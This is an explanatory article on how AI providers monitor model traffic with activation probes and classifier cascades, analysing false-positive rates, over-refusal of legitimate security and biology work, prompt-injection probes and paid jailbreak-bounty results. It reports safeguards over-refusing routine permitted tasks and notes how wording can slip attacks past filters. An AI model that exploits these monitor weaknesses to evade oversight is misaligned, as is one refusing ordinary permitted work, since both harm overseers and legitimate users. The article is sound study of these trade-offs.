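All these estimates depend on the reviewers' labels. If reviewers wrongly marked 1% of harmless exchanges as harmful, their estimate of missed attacks in 10 million exchanges would include about 100,000 harmless ones, and the estimated recall would be close to zero.

The opposite error inflates the measured false-positive rate. Let m be the share of examples labeled benign that are really harmful. A test would then measure

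measured false-positive rate = (1 − m)f + mr

If the true false-positive rate is 0.05%, recall is 90% and 1 in 1,000 examples labeled benign is actually misuse, the measured false-positive rate is about 0.14%. Nearly two thirds of the apparent false alarms would be correct flags. A larger test set with the same share of wrong labels would reduce the random error in the estimate, but the estimate would still center on 0.14%.

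Alfano and colleagues read benign-labeled chunks that the probe had flagged in harmful sessions, and many seemed to contain harmful content that the labeling model had missed. They left the labels and the published rates unchanged, so the false-positive rate of 10.83% for chunks is probably too high.

The definition of an attack can also change a very small false-positive rate. *On Preempting Advanced Persistent Threats Using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2019) tested an intrusion detector called PULSAR on a live computer system. PULSAR raised an average of nine false alarms a day among about 94,000 events. Three corresponded to malicious files that users had downloaded by mistake but never opened, and the other six followed attempts to exploit a known weakness in web software. Counting the three downloads as correct detections would lower the false-positive rate by a third, and counting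 the exploit attempts as well would lower it to zero.

*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), which revisits Axelsson's argument, recommends that researchers analyze false positives as closely as true positives. This is practical at very low rates, because a test with 190,000 benign examples and a false-positive rate of 0.05% produces only about 95 flags. But checking only the flagged examples can lower the measured rate and never raise it, so a company is tempted to explain away its mistakes. A fairer method is to mix flagged and unflagged examples and hide the scores from the reviewers.

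Excluding ambiguous examples can matter as much as mislabeling them. The labeling model in the Iris study left 99 of about 117,000 request and assistance chunks in the test data unlabeled. If all 99 were benign and the probe flagged every one, including them would add about 0.1 percentage points to the chunk false-positive rate. That increase is small compared with a rate of 5%, but it is twice the target of a company aiming for 0.05%.

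## Why legitimate security and science work gets flagged

At its stricter setting, the Iris probe flagged benign sessions from a supplier of cyber-related conversations at about 40 times the rate of ordinary coding sessions. Specialists face more false alarms for two reasons. First, a probe may rely on misleading cues, such as topic words, tone or patterns in code, which are common in attacks but do not make a request harmful. Second, the text may lack the facts needed to judge whether a request is harmful, such as who is asking, why, and with whose permission. Better training can reduce a probe's reliance on misleading cues, but it cannot supply missing facts.

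### Misleading cues and missing facts

Training can make a probe rely on any feature that differs between the harmful and harmless examples. If most of the training texts that name a certain pathogen are harmful, the name alone will raise the score.

McKenzie and colleagues found an error of this kind in their probe for high-stakes situations. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not when they removed the word "emergency". Jokes also sometimes lowered the scores of prompts that really were high-stakes. The probe made these errors even though the researchers had tried to prevent them. Their first training examples had relied too heavily on particular words, so they generated more varied ones and used a simple word-counting classifier to find and remove examples dominated by giveaway words.

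Anyone who reads the delivery question can see that it is harmless, so a better classifier could get it right. That is not true of the penetration tester and the fired employee who type the same request. To a probe in training, they are identical inputs with opposite labels. If a share q of the people who send a certain text are attackers, and the probe gives that text a score of p, its average training error is

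−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = q. If 1 sender in 100 is an attacker, the best score for the text is 0.01, whoever sends it. Given 1,000 such requests, the company can either flag them all, which stops 10 attackers and interrupts 990 professionals, or flag none. More training data would give a better estimate of q but would not separate the attackers from the professionals.

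Biology has the same problem. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) describes three proteins that a biosecurity classifier (not an activation probe) wrongly flagged: a tick-saliva protein used in research on blood thinners, an antimicrobial peptide, and a protein from the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* that scientists study to understand inflammation. Each has a clear medical or research use, but its origin or function is associated with harm, and its sequence does not show why someone wants it.

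Published false-positive rates mostly measure the effect of misleading cues, because the people or models who label test sets also see only the text. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts choose and label the short hard negatives for the Gemini tests, which include requests to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked or to check code for vulnerabilities, and questions from students on security training platforms. An expert can recognize these as benign from the text. A real tester's request that reads exactly like an attack would probably be labeled an attack, and flagging it would count as correct, so the published rates leave out many of the interruptions that professionals experience.

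### Security requests in the Gemini tests

Compared with ordinary prompts, every classifier in the Gemini study made far more mistakes even on requests that experts could recognize as benign. The table gives results for three probes and three language models prompted to act as classifiers. The multi-turn conversations are synthetic. The benign ones develop like attacks that gradually reveal their purpose, but they never become malicious.

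| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Short benign security prompts flagged | Multi-turn benign security conversations flagged | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 11.48% | 8.58% | 26.25% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 5.37% | 6.56% | 9.74% | 32.05% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 16.78% | 75.41% | 11.37% | 5.41% |
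| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.09% | 19.67% | 8.58% | 13.51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.71% | 13.11% | 16.01% | 20.85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.50% | 14.75% | 11.37% | 27.41% |

The selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the same share of short attacks, but Flash flagged about twice as many short security prompts. On multi-turn conversations, Flash also raised more false alarms but missed about half as many attacks as the selected probe. The linear probe missed even fewer, but it flagged three quarters of the benign conversations.

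The security test sets are small. Kramár and colleagues list 33,132 ordinary short test prompts but give no counts for the hard negatives. The percentages in the table fit about 149 short prompts and 61 conversations. If those counts are right, the selected probe flagged 10 of the short prompts and 7 of the conversations, while Flash flagged 21 and 12. Seven flags in 61 conversations are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 22%, so the difference between the two classifiers on conversations could easily be due to chance. The difference between security prompts and ordinary prompts is much too large to be due to chance.

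Suppose 1% of a company's benign traffic is security work and the rates for short prompts apply. In 100,000 benign requests, the selected probe would flag about 67 of the 1,000 security requests and 693 of the 99,000 ordinary ones. Security work would account for about 9% of the false flags, and each security request would be nearly ten times as likely to be flagged as an ordinary one.

Flash would wrongly flag about 141 security requests and 297 ordinary ones. That is 438 false flags, against 760 for the probe, but about a third of Flash's would be on security requests. A company that compared only the overall false-positive rates would prefer Flash, and would interrupt twice as many security requests as it would with the probe.

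### Unequal error rates between groups

A stricter threshold lowers false-positive rates for all users but does not necessarily make them more equal. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks less weight, the selected probe's false-positive rates on ordinary prompts and on short security prompts both fell by about 70%. Security prompts were therefore still nearly ten times as likely as ordinary prompts to be flagged, although their new rate of 2.01% probably represents only three flagged prompts.

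A company might defend the difference by pointing out that misuse is more common in security work. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 requests from security teams' accounts is harmful, compared with 1 in 100,000 from other accounts, and that recall is 90% for both. With false-positive rates of 6.71% for security teams and 0.7% for other accounts, about 1.3% of flags on security teams would be correct, compared with 0.13% of flags on other accounts. Flags on security teams would then be about ten times as likely to be correct, although innocent members of those teams would still be about ten times as likely to be flagged as other innocent users.

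Equalizing the false-positive rates would widen the gap in precision. If the company lowered the security teams' rate to 0.7% without losing recall, about 11% of the flags on them would be correct, nearly 90 times the share for everyone else. A company generally cannot give groups with different base rates both equal false-positive rates and equal precision.

The false-positive rate is a fairer comparison for the people interrupted because it measures how often their own legitimate requests are stopped. Precision also depends on how much others in their field misuse the model, which an honest tester is not responsible for. Precision matters more to the company, which has to decide how much review each flag deserves.

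A probe's error rates can also differ by users' language. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe trained only on English text about biological misuse had an AUROC of 99.88% on English exchanges and 99.66% on non-English ones. The probe therefore ranked exchanges about equally well in both groups, but a single threshold could still produce different false-positive rates, which AUROC does not show.

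### Keywords in biology and chemistry

Classifiers with the same false-positive rate on general chat can have different rates on scientific requests. Cunningham and colleagues set their probe and two separate classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, then found that the probe flagged a larger share of benign scientific requests than the other two did. They do not report the size of the difference.

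He and colleagues, who include members of the Anthropic team behind that probe, offer an explanation in their April 2026 study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse. Probes that score text as it arrives tend to rely on a few high-scoring tokens. Experts and attackers in this field use many of the same terms, so a single disease name can determine whether text is flagged. The earlier probe's training data already contained many benign scientific exchanges, so they suspected the training method as well as the data.

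The earlier probe's training concentrates on the highest-scoring 16-token window, while the new method trains on the average of the eight highest-scoring windows in each exchange. Neighboring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so all eight can still come from one short passage.

The other change penalizes uneven scores in benign exchanges:

penalty = Σ pₜ(z̄ₜ − μ)² / Σ pₜ

Here z̄ₜ is the average logit of the window ending at token t, pₜ = σ(z̄ₜ/2) gives more weight to high-scoring windows, and μ is the weighted average of the logits. A benign exchange with one sharp spike has a larger penalty than one with even scores, so training pushes the spike down. He and colleagues left harmful exchanges out of the penalty because the harmful parts of a conversation may be far apart. Applying the penalty to all exchanges suppressed some real evidence and made detection slightly worse.

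He and colleagues' main measure is average recall over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale. With Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, it rose from 65.35% to 82.15% on the biology tests. Most of the gain came from averaging eight windows, which raised the figure to 78.83% without the penalty. They also report a 35.55% improvement in recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. These gains did not require accepting more false alarms, but the tests provide little evidence about rates as low as 0.05%.

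Attacks remained much harder to tell apart from harmless science questions than from general chat. In the chemistry tests, the new probe scored 87.63% on this measure when the harmless texts were WildChat conversations about other subjects, but 68.00% when the same attacks were compared with harmless chemistry questions from WildChat. The earlier probe scored 83.72% and 63.88%. The new method improved both results but left the gap between chemistry and other subjects almost unchanged.

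He and colleagues also built a test for keyword errors. They took about 64 terms associated with biological weapons and had a language model place them in innocent contexts such as crossword clues, spelling corrections, translations and questions about word origins. A second model rated how suspicious each prompt looked, and they kept only the 448 with the lowest rating. All the probes had a lower AUROC on this test than on the main biology tests. The new method beat the earlier one by 1.53 percentage points on Llama and 2.66 on Qwen3, another open model. The AUROC of a language model they had trained as a classifier fell by a similar amount, so keyword errors are not unique to probes.

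The earlier probe flagged a novelist who was considering "Neo-Ebola" as the name of a fictional disease, and the new one did not. But most of the probes, including the new one, flagged players asking for advice on Plague Inc., a game about spreading a disease. The new method treats sustained high scores as evidence of harm, so it is less likely to flag a novelist who mentions a virus briefly. He et al. acknowledge that it still performs worse on long professional conversations full of technical terms, such as a virologist's, because these can also produce sustained high scores.

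Commercial safety filters also appear to react strongly to wording. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard. One routine task called for peptides that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles antivenom work. One hazardous task was to help produce an unnamed protein, and only the attached sequence file revealed that it was toxic.

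Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. With GPT-5.5, the provider's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, while the model refused 4%. The difference between routine and hazardous refusal rates grew with the biosafety level of the work, at least over the lowest three of the four levels.

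These figures do not show that filters block real biologists more often than real attackers. Wintermute and colleagues wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words, while the routine ones were full of them, so a filter that reacts to wording was bound to do badly. They also don't count every refusal of a routine task as a mistake. Because the providers do not disclose how their filters work, the results cannot be attributed to probes. The results do show that a filter can miss a fact the user has supplied. The cobra task names its toxin in the request, but the hazardous protein can be identified only by analyzing the file.

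### Training on harmless look-alikes

An obvious remedy is to train on hard negatives, so that topic words no longer distinguish harmful examples from harmless ones. The Gemini study lists both short and multi-turn hard negatives among its training data, but Kramár and colleagues did not report results without them, so the study does not show how much they help.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, October 2026) measured the effect in probes that detect instructions planted in the files and messages an AI agent reads. The attacker is a third party rather than the user, but these probes can learn misleading cues in the same way.

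In the usual training data, the harmful examples are moments just after the agent has read planted text, and the harmless ones are other moments in the same attacked runs. The two groups therefore also differ in how far the task has progressed and how much the agent has just read. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers describing only position and length, with no information from the model. It separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications included in its training data.

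They then added two kinds of matched examples. A clean twin is the same moment of the same task without the planted text. A look-alike keeps the attack's formatting but replaces its instruction with a harmless notice, such as a change to a meeting time. The table gives median results for six open models. The first four rows use a threshold of 0.5. The last row covers only attacks that fooled the agent and uses a threshold meant to flag 1% of normal material in the training applications.

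| Result | Familiar applications, standard probe | Familiar applications, matched training | New applications, standard probe | New applications, matched training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes flagged | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to human readers flagged | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attacks without special formatting caught | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
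| Successful attacks caught | 79% | 95% | 80% | 82% |

In familiar applications, the matched examples removed most of the false alarms with almost no loss of recall. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the probe caught far fewer of the attacks that had no special formatting. Most of the improvement from 79% to 95% in the last row came from switching to a new classifier, which reached 91% with the standard data. The switch explains only a small part of the fall in false alarms, because with the standard data the new classifier still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes in familiar applications.

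The harmless training examples had to match the attacks closely. In a separate comparison in familiar applications, adding clean twins reduced the share of twins flagged from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean examples from other points in the tasks reduced it only to 45%. Twins did little to stop false alarms on look-alikes. Stopping those required training on look-alikes too. Even with that training, when Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two attack formats that the training look-alikes had not covered, the probe still flagged 49% of them, compared with 92% after standard training.

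For a harm probe, a matched pair might be two long sessions that use the same tools and commands, one against a practice machine and the other against a hospital's live network. Training on such pairs could make the probe give less weight to the commands and more to the target. But pairs that differ only in a sentence such as "my client has approved this test" would train it to rely on a claim that anyone can type. Without that sentence, the two texts are identical, so the probe can't learn to tell them apart.

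### Setting thresholds on an application's own traffic

A company can also leave the probe unchanged and set the threshold using normal traffic from the application where the probe will run. This requires no examples of attacks, and it corrects for unusually high scores on the application's harmless text, whatever the cause.

Kale and Vishwanath tested this with a threshold meant to flag 1% of the new application's normal material. The table shows what share of successful attacks the probe would catch, and how many items it would send to a second check if 1% of all items contained an attack.

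| Probe and source of threshold, new applications | Second checks per million items | Successful attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Standard probe, training applications | 60,000 | 80% |
| Standard probe, new application | 23,000 | 87% |
| Matched training, training applications | 37,000 | 82% |
| Matched training, new application | 21,000 | 74% |

Using the new application's own traffic reduced the number of checks for both probes, but it raised recall for the standard probe and lowered it for the probe with matched training. The threshold is so strict that most clean twins score below it even on the standard probe, so that probe's reliance on misleading cues causes fewer false flags.

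That reliance becomes a problem again if the traffic changes. Kale and Vishwanath estimated what would happen if half of the normal items contained a harmless instruction to a human reader. With thresholds from the new application, the standard probe would require about 81,000 checks per million items, and the probe with matched training about 45,000. The threshold can also miss its target without such a change. For one model in a familiar application setting, a threshold meant to flag 1% of normal material flagged 16% of it in tasks not used to set the threshold.

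Labeled examples from the application can improve the probe itself. McKenzie and colleagues found that 32 examples, 16 of them high-stakes, were enough to raise its average AUROC. They did not report how the added examples affected false alarms at a strict threshold. Without such examples, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate, while the best language model they tested caught 55%. Collecting 16 examples of medical or financial risk is also much easier than collecting 16 real attempts to build a weapon.

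For security work, a separate threshold could reduce recall a lot. Raising the threshold enough to cut the selected Gemini probe's false-positive rate on security prompts to 2.01% doubled the number of short attacks it missed, and that rate was still well above the original 0.7% for ordinary prompts. Setting thresholds from individual accounts' traffic is also risky. An attacker's requests would score high, and if the company treated those scores as normal, it would raise the threshold for an account it needed to flag.

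## Escalating flagged traffic to heavier review

A company can keep its probe's threshold low without blocking many more people if a high score only sends the exchange to a better classifier. In this arrangement, called a cascade, the first stage uses little computing and screens everything, while the second uses more and reads only what the first flags. In the simplest version, only the second stage can block. A false alarm at the first stage then uses some extra computing and perhaps causes the user a short pause. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares sending an exchange to the second stage with escalating a request to a manager.

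The other reason to use a cascade is to save compute. Alfano and colleagues note that probes used alone tend to be less accurate than language models trained or prompted to classify text. Those models take more compute, so a cascade runs them only on the small share of traffic where their classifications might matter.

### How the error rates combine

Let r₁ and f₁ be the shares of harmful and benign exchanges that the first stage escalates. Let r₂ and f₂ be the shares of those escalated exchanges that the second stage flags. If the system blocks only what both stages flag, then

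combined recall = r₁ × r₂

combined false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

Suppose the first stage escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and 5% of benign ones, and the second stage blocks 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 1% of the benign ones. Together they block about 90% of harmful exchanges and 0.05% of benign ones. In a million exchanges, about 50,000 benign ones go to the second stage, which blocks only about 500 of them. If the first stage did the blocking by itself at the same threshold, it would block all 50,000.

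The likelihood ratios multiply too. A flag from the first stage multiplies the odds of misuse by 0.95/0.05, or 19, and a flag from the second multiplies them by a further 95, so the two flags together multiply the odds by about 1,800.

These calculations use the second stage's error rates on escalated traffic. Companies often test a classifier on ordinary traffic instead, and those rates give the right answer only if the two stages make independent errors. Their errors are rarely independent, because if a probe misclassifies a virologist's question, a text classifier is likely to misclassify it too.

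The table shows how much this matters, assuming that both classifiers have 95% recall on all harmful traffic and that their false-positive rates on all benign traffic are 5% and 1%.

| How the two classifiers' errors overlap | Harmful exchanges blocked | Benign exchanges blocked per million |
|---|---|---|
| They never make the same mistake | 90% | 0 |
| Their errors are independent | 90.25% | 500 |
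| Their errors overlap as much as possible | 95% | 10,000 |

When the two classifiers tend to make the same errors, recall improves slightly because they miss the same attacks instead of different ones. But the number of blocked benign exchanges can rise to 20 times what it would be if their errors were independent. A company that multiplies two separately measured false-positive rates could therefore badly underestimate how many users it will block. It can avoid this by measuring the second stage's false-positive rate on benign exchanges that the first stage has escalated.

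An attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the first stage catches 95% of attacks, even a perfect second stage cannot raise the overall detection rate above 95%. Engineers therefore set the first threshold low and accept many false alarms.

Other checks can still catch some of the attacks a probe misses. The model may refuse the request, another classifier may flag it, or a system that examines an account's history may find it later. The probe also scores each new token and exchange, so it may flag an attack it missed earlier, although an attacker whose wording scored low once may well score low again.

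### Anthropic's cascade

The system that Cunningham and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It works in four steps:

1. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes.
2. If the score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic has trained for this task. It reads the user's input together with the model's response.
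3. The system combines the two logits into a final score: 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.
4. If the final score exceeds a second threshold, the system refuses the request.

The final decision therefore depends on both the probe's score and the text classifier's. The higher the probe's score, the lower the classifier's must be for an exchange to pass. If the final threshold were 0, for example, an exchange with a probe logit of 2 would pass if the classifier's logit were below about −2.4. With a probe logit of 6, the classifier's would have to be below about −7.3.

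Cunningham and colleagues combined the scores because the probe and the text classifier seem to pick up different signals. On their red-team exchanges, the pair missed fewer attacks than either classifier alone or a pair of text classifiers. The probe and the Haiku classifier also ranked the attacks less similarly than the two text classifiers did. The researchers chose the weights for this comparison on the test data, which inflates the result slightly, but equal weights did almost as well.

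That evidence concerns attacks. The number of legitimate users blocked depends on whether the two classifiers make the same mistakes on benign exchanges, which Cunningham and colleagues do not report.

They tested the whole system on live traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in a shadow deployment that recorded its decisions without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system marked 0.05% for refusal. Out of a million exchanges, that is about 55,000 escalated and 500 marked for refusal. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of what it received.

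By the earlier calculation, at most 2% of these refusals can be correct if 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful. At most 1 in 5,500 of the escalated exchanges would be harmful. The second stage reduces the traffic by a factor of 110, compared with 18 for the probe, so it does more to protect legitimate users.

### What the cascade saved

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems that Anthropic built one after another. The table shows each system's compute use as a percentage of the first system's. The last column shows the number of attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

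| System | Relative cost | Live traffic refused | Serious attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The probe's clearest advantage is its low cost. In the cascade of two text classifiers, the first stage cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore cost about 0.43 times as much as running the second classifier on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. A probe costs almost nothing to run and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the cascade's cost. This matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues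 report. The saving is about fortyfold compared with the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The new probe-based system refused about 140 more exchanges per million than the cascade it replaced. Anthropic accepted somewhat more refusals in exchange for a system that uses much less compute, although the increase could also reflect changes in traffic between the measurements.

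In testing, Cunningham and colleagues gave the first two systems in the table, and the second stage of the text cascade when used alone, a refusal budget of 0.1% of WildChat conversations, or 1,000 per million. All of them refused less than 0.1% of live traffic, but the first refused almost twice as much as the second. A budget measured on a public dataset is therefore only a rough guide to how many users a system will interrupt.

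Cunningham and colleagues give two refusal rates for the original system, 0.38% and 0.073%. The first comes from Sharma and colleagues, who introduced Constitutional Classifiers in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues measured the second on their own version of that system, set to the WildChat budget, during its first week of live use. They do not explain the gap, but differences in thresholds, models and traffic could all contribute.

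The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. A rate of 0.05% is 87% lower than 0.38%, which is the reduction Anthropic reports in its public summary, but about 32% lower than 0.073%. The summary also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but it is a flag rate, so it includes any correct refusals.

### Results from paid attackers

Anthropic offered rewards of up to $35,000 to people who could get past the probe-based cascade. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious attack, after 30 hours of work. No attack got the model to answer all eight questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives.

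This is the lowest rate of the four systems, but one success is too few to rank them firmly. At the text cascade's rate of 5 in 569,000, we would expect 1.7 successes in 198,000 attempts, with about a 48% chance of seeing one or none. Even at the original system's rate, that chance would be about 12%. The results give no sign that the cheaper system is weaker, but they can't establish that it is stronger.

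A reward program also draws a limited range of attackers. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the program found attacks on the text cascade that worked across many questions, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

### Gemini's two thresholds

In Google's cascade, Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe's score. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model, which answers yes or no.

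The two thresholds change the arithmetic, because some flags never get a second opinion:

recall = share of attacks above the upper threshold + (share in the band × the model's recall there)

The same formula gives the false-positive rate when benign prompts replace attacks. Suppose 60% of attacks score above the upper threshold, 35% fall in the band and 5% score below it. If the language model catches 90% of those in the band, total recall is 91.5%. Suppose also that 0.05% of benign prompts score above the band, 8% fall in it, and the language model wrongly flags 1% of those in the band. The false-positive rate is then 0.13%.

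If the company instead sent every prompt above the lower threshold to the language model, and the model had the same error rates on them, recall would fall to 85.5% and the false-positive rate to about 0.08%. The upper threshold thus prevents the language model from wrongly clearing harmful prompts that the probe scores very high, but it also prevents the model from clearing benign prompts with such scores.

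Kramár and colleagues describe two ways to choose the band. The simpler method starts with the threshold the probe would use alone and extends the band an equal distance on each side. A wider band uses more compute because the language model processes more prompts. This method is weaker when the language model is more useful on one side of the threshold than on the other.

The better method is to try every possible pair of thresholds. The researchers measure how much compute each pair uses and calculate its weighted error with the same formula that Kramár and colleagues used to choose the probe's threshold. They discard any pair if another uses less compute and has a lower weighted error. The remaining pairs form a curve of the best available tradeoffs between compute and error.

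A company can also get results between those of two pairs by randomly choosing which pair to apply to each prompt. If one pair defers 2% of prompts with an error of 2.4%, and another defers 10% with an error of 2.0%, using each pair half the time defers 6% with an error of 2.2%.

Kramár and colleagues report that deferring to Gemini 2.5 Flash on 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, and that a cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. If all prompts cost the same to check, a fiftieth of the cost would mean deferring about 2% of them, so the two results probably come from different deferral rates.

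Sending even more prompts to Flash made the results worse. This fits the earlier finding that Flash wrongly flagged 14% of short security prompts, about twice the selected probe's rate. A company that escalates too much may replace the probe's correct decisions with the language model's incorrect ones.

The margins of error are wide, so most settings on the curve are statistically hard to distinguish. Kramár and colleagues also drew the curve by trying thresholds on the test data. They consider this harmless because they varied only one quantity, but it can make the best setting look slightly better than it would on new prompts.

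### OpenAI's activation classifiers

OpenAI describes two ways that GPT-5.6 conversations can reach a second check. In the first, fast classifiers check all conversations for text related to cybersecurity or to biological and chemical risks. If any of them flags the text, a language model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner decides what kind of threat, if any, the response poses, and blocks high-risk responses. To flag text, the Sol and Terra versions use both activation classifiers and older topic classifiers, while the cheaper Luna version uses only the older ones.

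The second route pauses the answer on the user's screen. It exists only on Sol and Terra, and OpenAI uses it for higher-risk cases. The activation classifiers trigger it when they detect signs that the model may be about to produce harmful content, and the concerning conversations go to the same safety reasoner.

A topic classifier works correctly when it escalates a virologist's routine question. Almost everything a specialist asks may therefore go to the safety reasoner, which has to separate legitimate from harmful work by itself. Anthropic's probe screens for harm from the start, so more specialist requests may pass without a second check, but the probe can miss attacks that a topic classifier would have escalated.

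Escalating when any classifier flags the text also reduces final misses. If two classifiers with independent errors catch 90% and 80% of relevant text, together they catch 98%. But their false alarms also add up, so if one escalates 5% of unrelated traffic and the other 4%, the safety reasoner may receive up to 9% of it.

Errors that overlap can remove most of this benefit, and OpenAI's recall figures suggest that they do for cybersecurity.

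| Test set | Caught from the prompt | Caught from the model's output | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If the two checks made independent errors, together they would catch 98.7% of biology cases and 94.9% of cybersecurity cases. This assumes that "overall" counts a case that either check caught, and that both checks covered the same cases. The reported cybersecurity result is barely better than checking the output alone, so the two checks seem to miss mostly the same cases. A third check of the same kind might add little.

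OpenAI estimates that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and acknowledges that they can inconvenience benign users. It does not report how much of the additional blocked activity was legitimate work, so readers cannot judge whether the second check protects those users.

The GPT-5.6 system card does not describe the internal design of the activation classifiers. Alfano and colleagues cite Makelov and colleagues (2026), who worked on OpenAI's probes, for a method called fixed-query attention, a form of the attention probe described earlier. For each weighted average, the system stores only two running totals, the weighted sum of the values and the sum of the weights, and updates both with each new token. Computing a new score therefore takes little compute at any point in a long answer, and a system needs such scores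 to pause an answer partway through.

### Changes in the GPT-6 models

OpenAI kept the same cascade for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The main addition for misuse is that, for accounts OpenAI considers high-risk, the monitoring system reads more context and the model refuses a wider range of dual-use requests. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna.

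An outside test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, gives some idea of how the balance changed. SecureBio sent each protected model some requests it thought the model should refuse and some benign ones. Astra refused 82.9% of the first group, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of the benign requests, up from 1%. Sol was therefore about 66 times as likely to refuse a request from the first group as a benign one, while Astra was about 18 times as likely.

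Part of this change may come from the model rather than the cascade. OpenAI had also trained Astra to be more cautious about biology, and SecureBio counted a request as refused whether the system blocked it or the model gave no useful answer. But it makes little difference to a biologist which part of the system refused.

### Delay

Escalation delays the user even when the second check clears the exchange. Suppose the second check takes two seconds and the first stage escalates 5.5% of exchanges. The average delay is about a tenth of a second per exchange, which few people would notice. But if an AI agent doing security work makes 200 tool calls and the system escalates 60% of them, the checks add four minutes to the task. A company that reports only its average delay would hide the much longer delays for users like this one.

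In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI warned that its checks might interrupt legitimate tasks, including those in which an agent runs for a long time. The system can pause at many points during such a task, and a single mistaken block can waste the work already done.

### Human review

People can judge some cases better than a classifier can, but they are far too slow to review every flag. Suppose a company handles 100 million exchanges a day and refuses 0.05% of them, or 50,000. If each review takes five minutes and a reviewer completes 80 a day, the company would need 625 reviewers to check every refusal. If a probe escalated 5.5% of all exchanges, reviewing them would require nearly 69,000 people.

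Companies therefore reserve manual review for a small part of the traffic, such as traffic from some of the accounts that reach OpenAI's risk levels. A business that builds a product on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each user. OpenAI can then review or restrict one person instead of the whole product.

Even a small queue can become slow when it is nearly full. In a simple model where cases arrive at random and the time each one takes varies randomly, the average time from flag to decision is

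1 / (μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of cases that the team can complete in a day and λ is the number that arrive. If a team can complete 500 and receives 450, a case takes about half an hour on average. If arrivals rise by 9%, to 490, a case takes 2.4 hours, five times as long. Above 500, the backlog grows without limit. A model update that doubles the false-positive rate could overwhelm the team, so a company has to consider its reviewers' capacity when it sets the thresholds for sending cases to them.

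Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose they receive 500 flagged exchanges, of which 10 are harmful. If they recognize 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirm 2% of the benign ones, they will confirm 9 real cases and about 10 mistaken ones. If the company then punishes the user behind each confirmed exchange, more than half of the people it punishes will be innocent.

A second reviewer could check just those 19 confirmed cases. If both reviewers had the same error rates and judged independently, about 8 real cases and 0.2 mistaken ones would remain. This is also a cascade, and it adds only 19 reviews to the original 500. But two people who read the same transcript with the same instructions may well make the same mistake, particularly if the second knows what the first decided.

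Reviewers may also lack the facts they need. From the text of a penetration test alone, a reviewer can't tell any better than a probe whether the client gave permission. Human review helps most when the reviewer can find out something new, for instance by reading the account's earlier activity or asking the user for a contract. That takes hours or days, so it suits decisions about suspending an account much better than decisions about a single answer. During the review, the provider must either leave a possible attacker with access or cut off a user who may be innocent.

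### Reviewing data that the company does not keep

Human reviewers have to read private conversations, and no one can review past activity unless those conversations were stored. Many businesses had zero-data-retention agreements with Anthropic, under which it discarded prompts and responses after analyzing them. This limits the safeguards to what they can detect in a single request.

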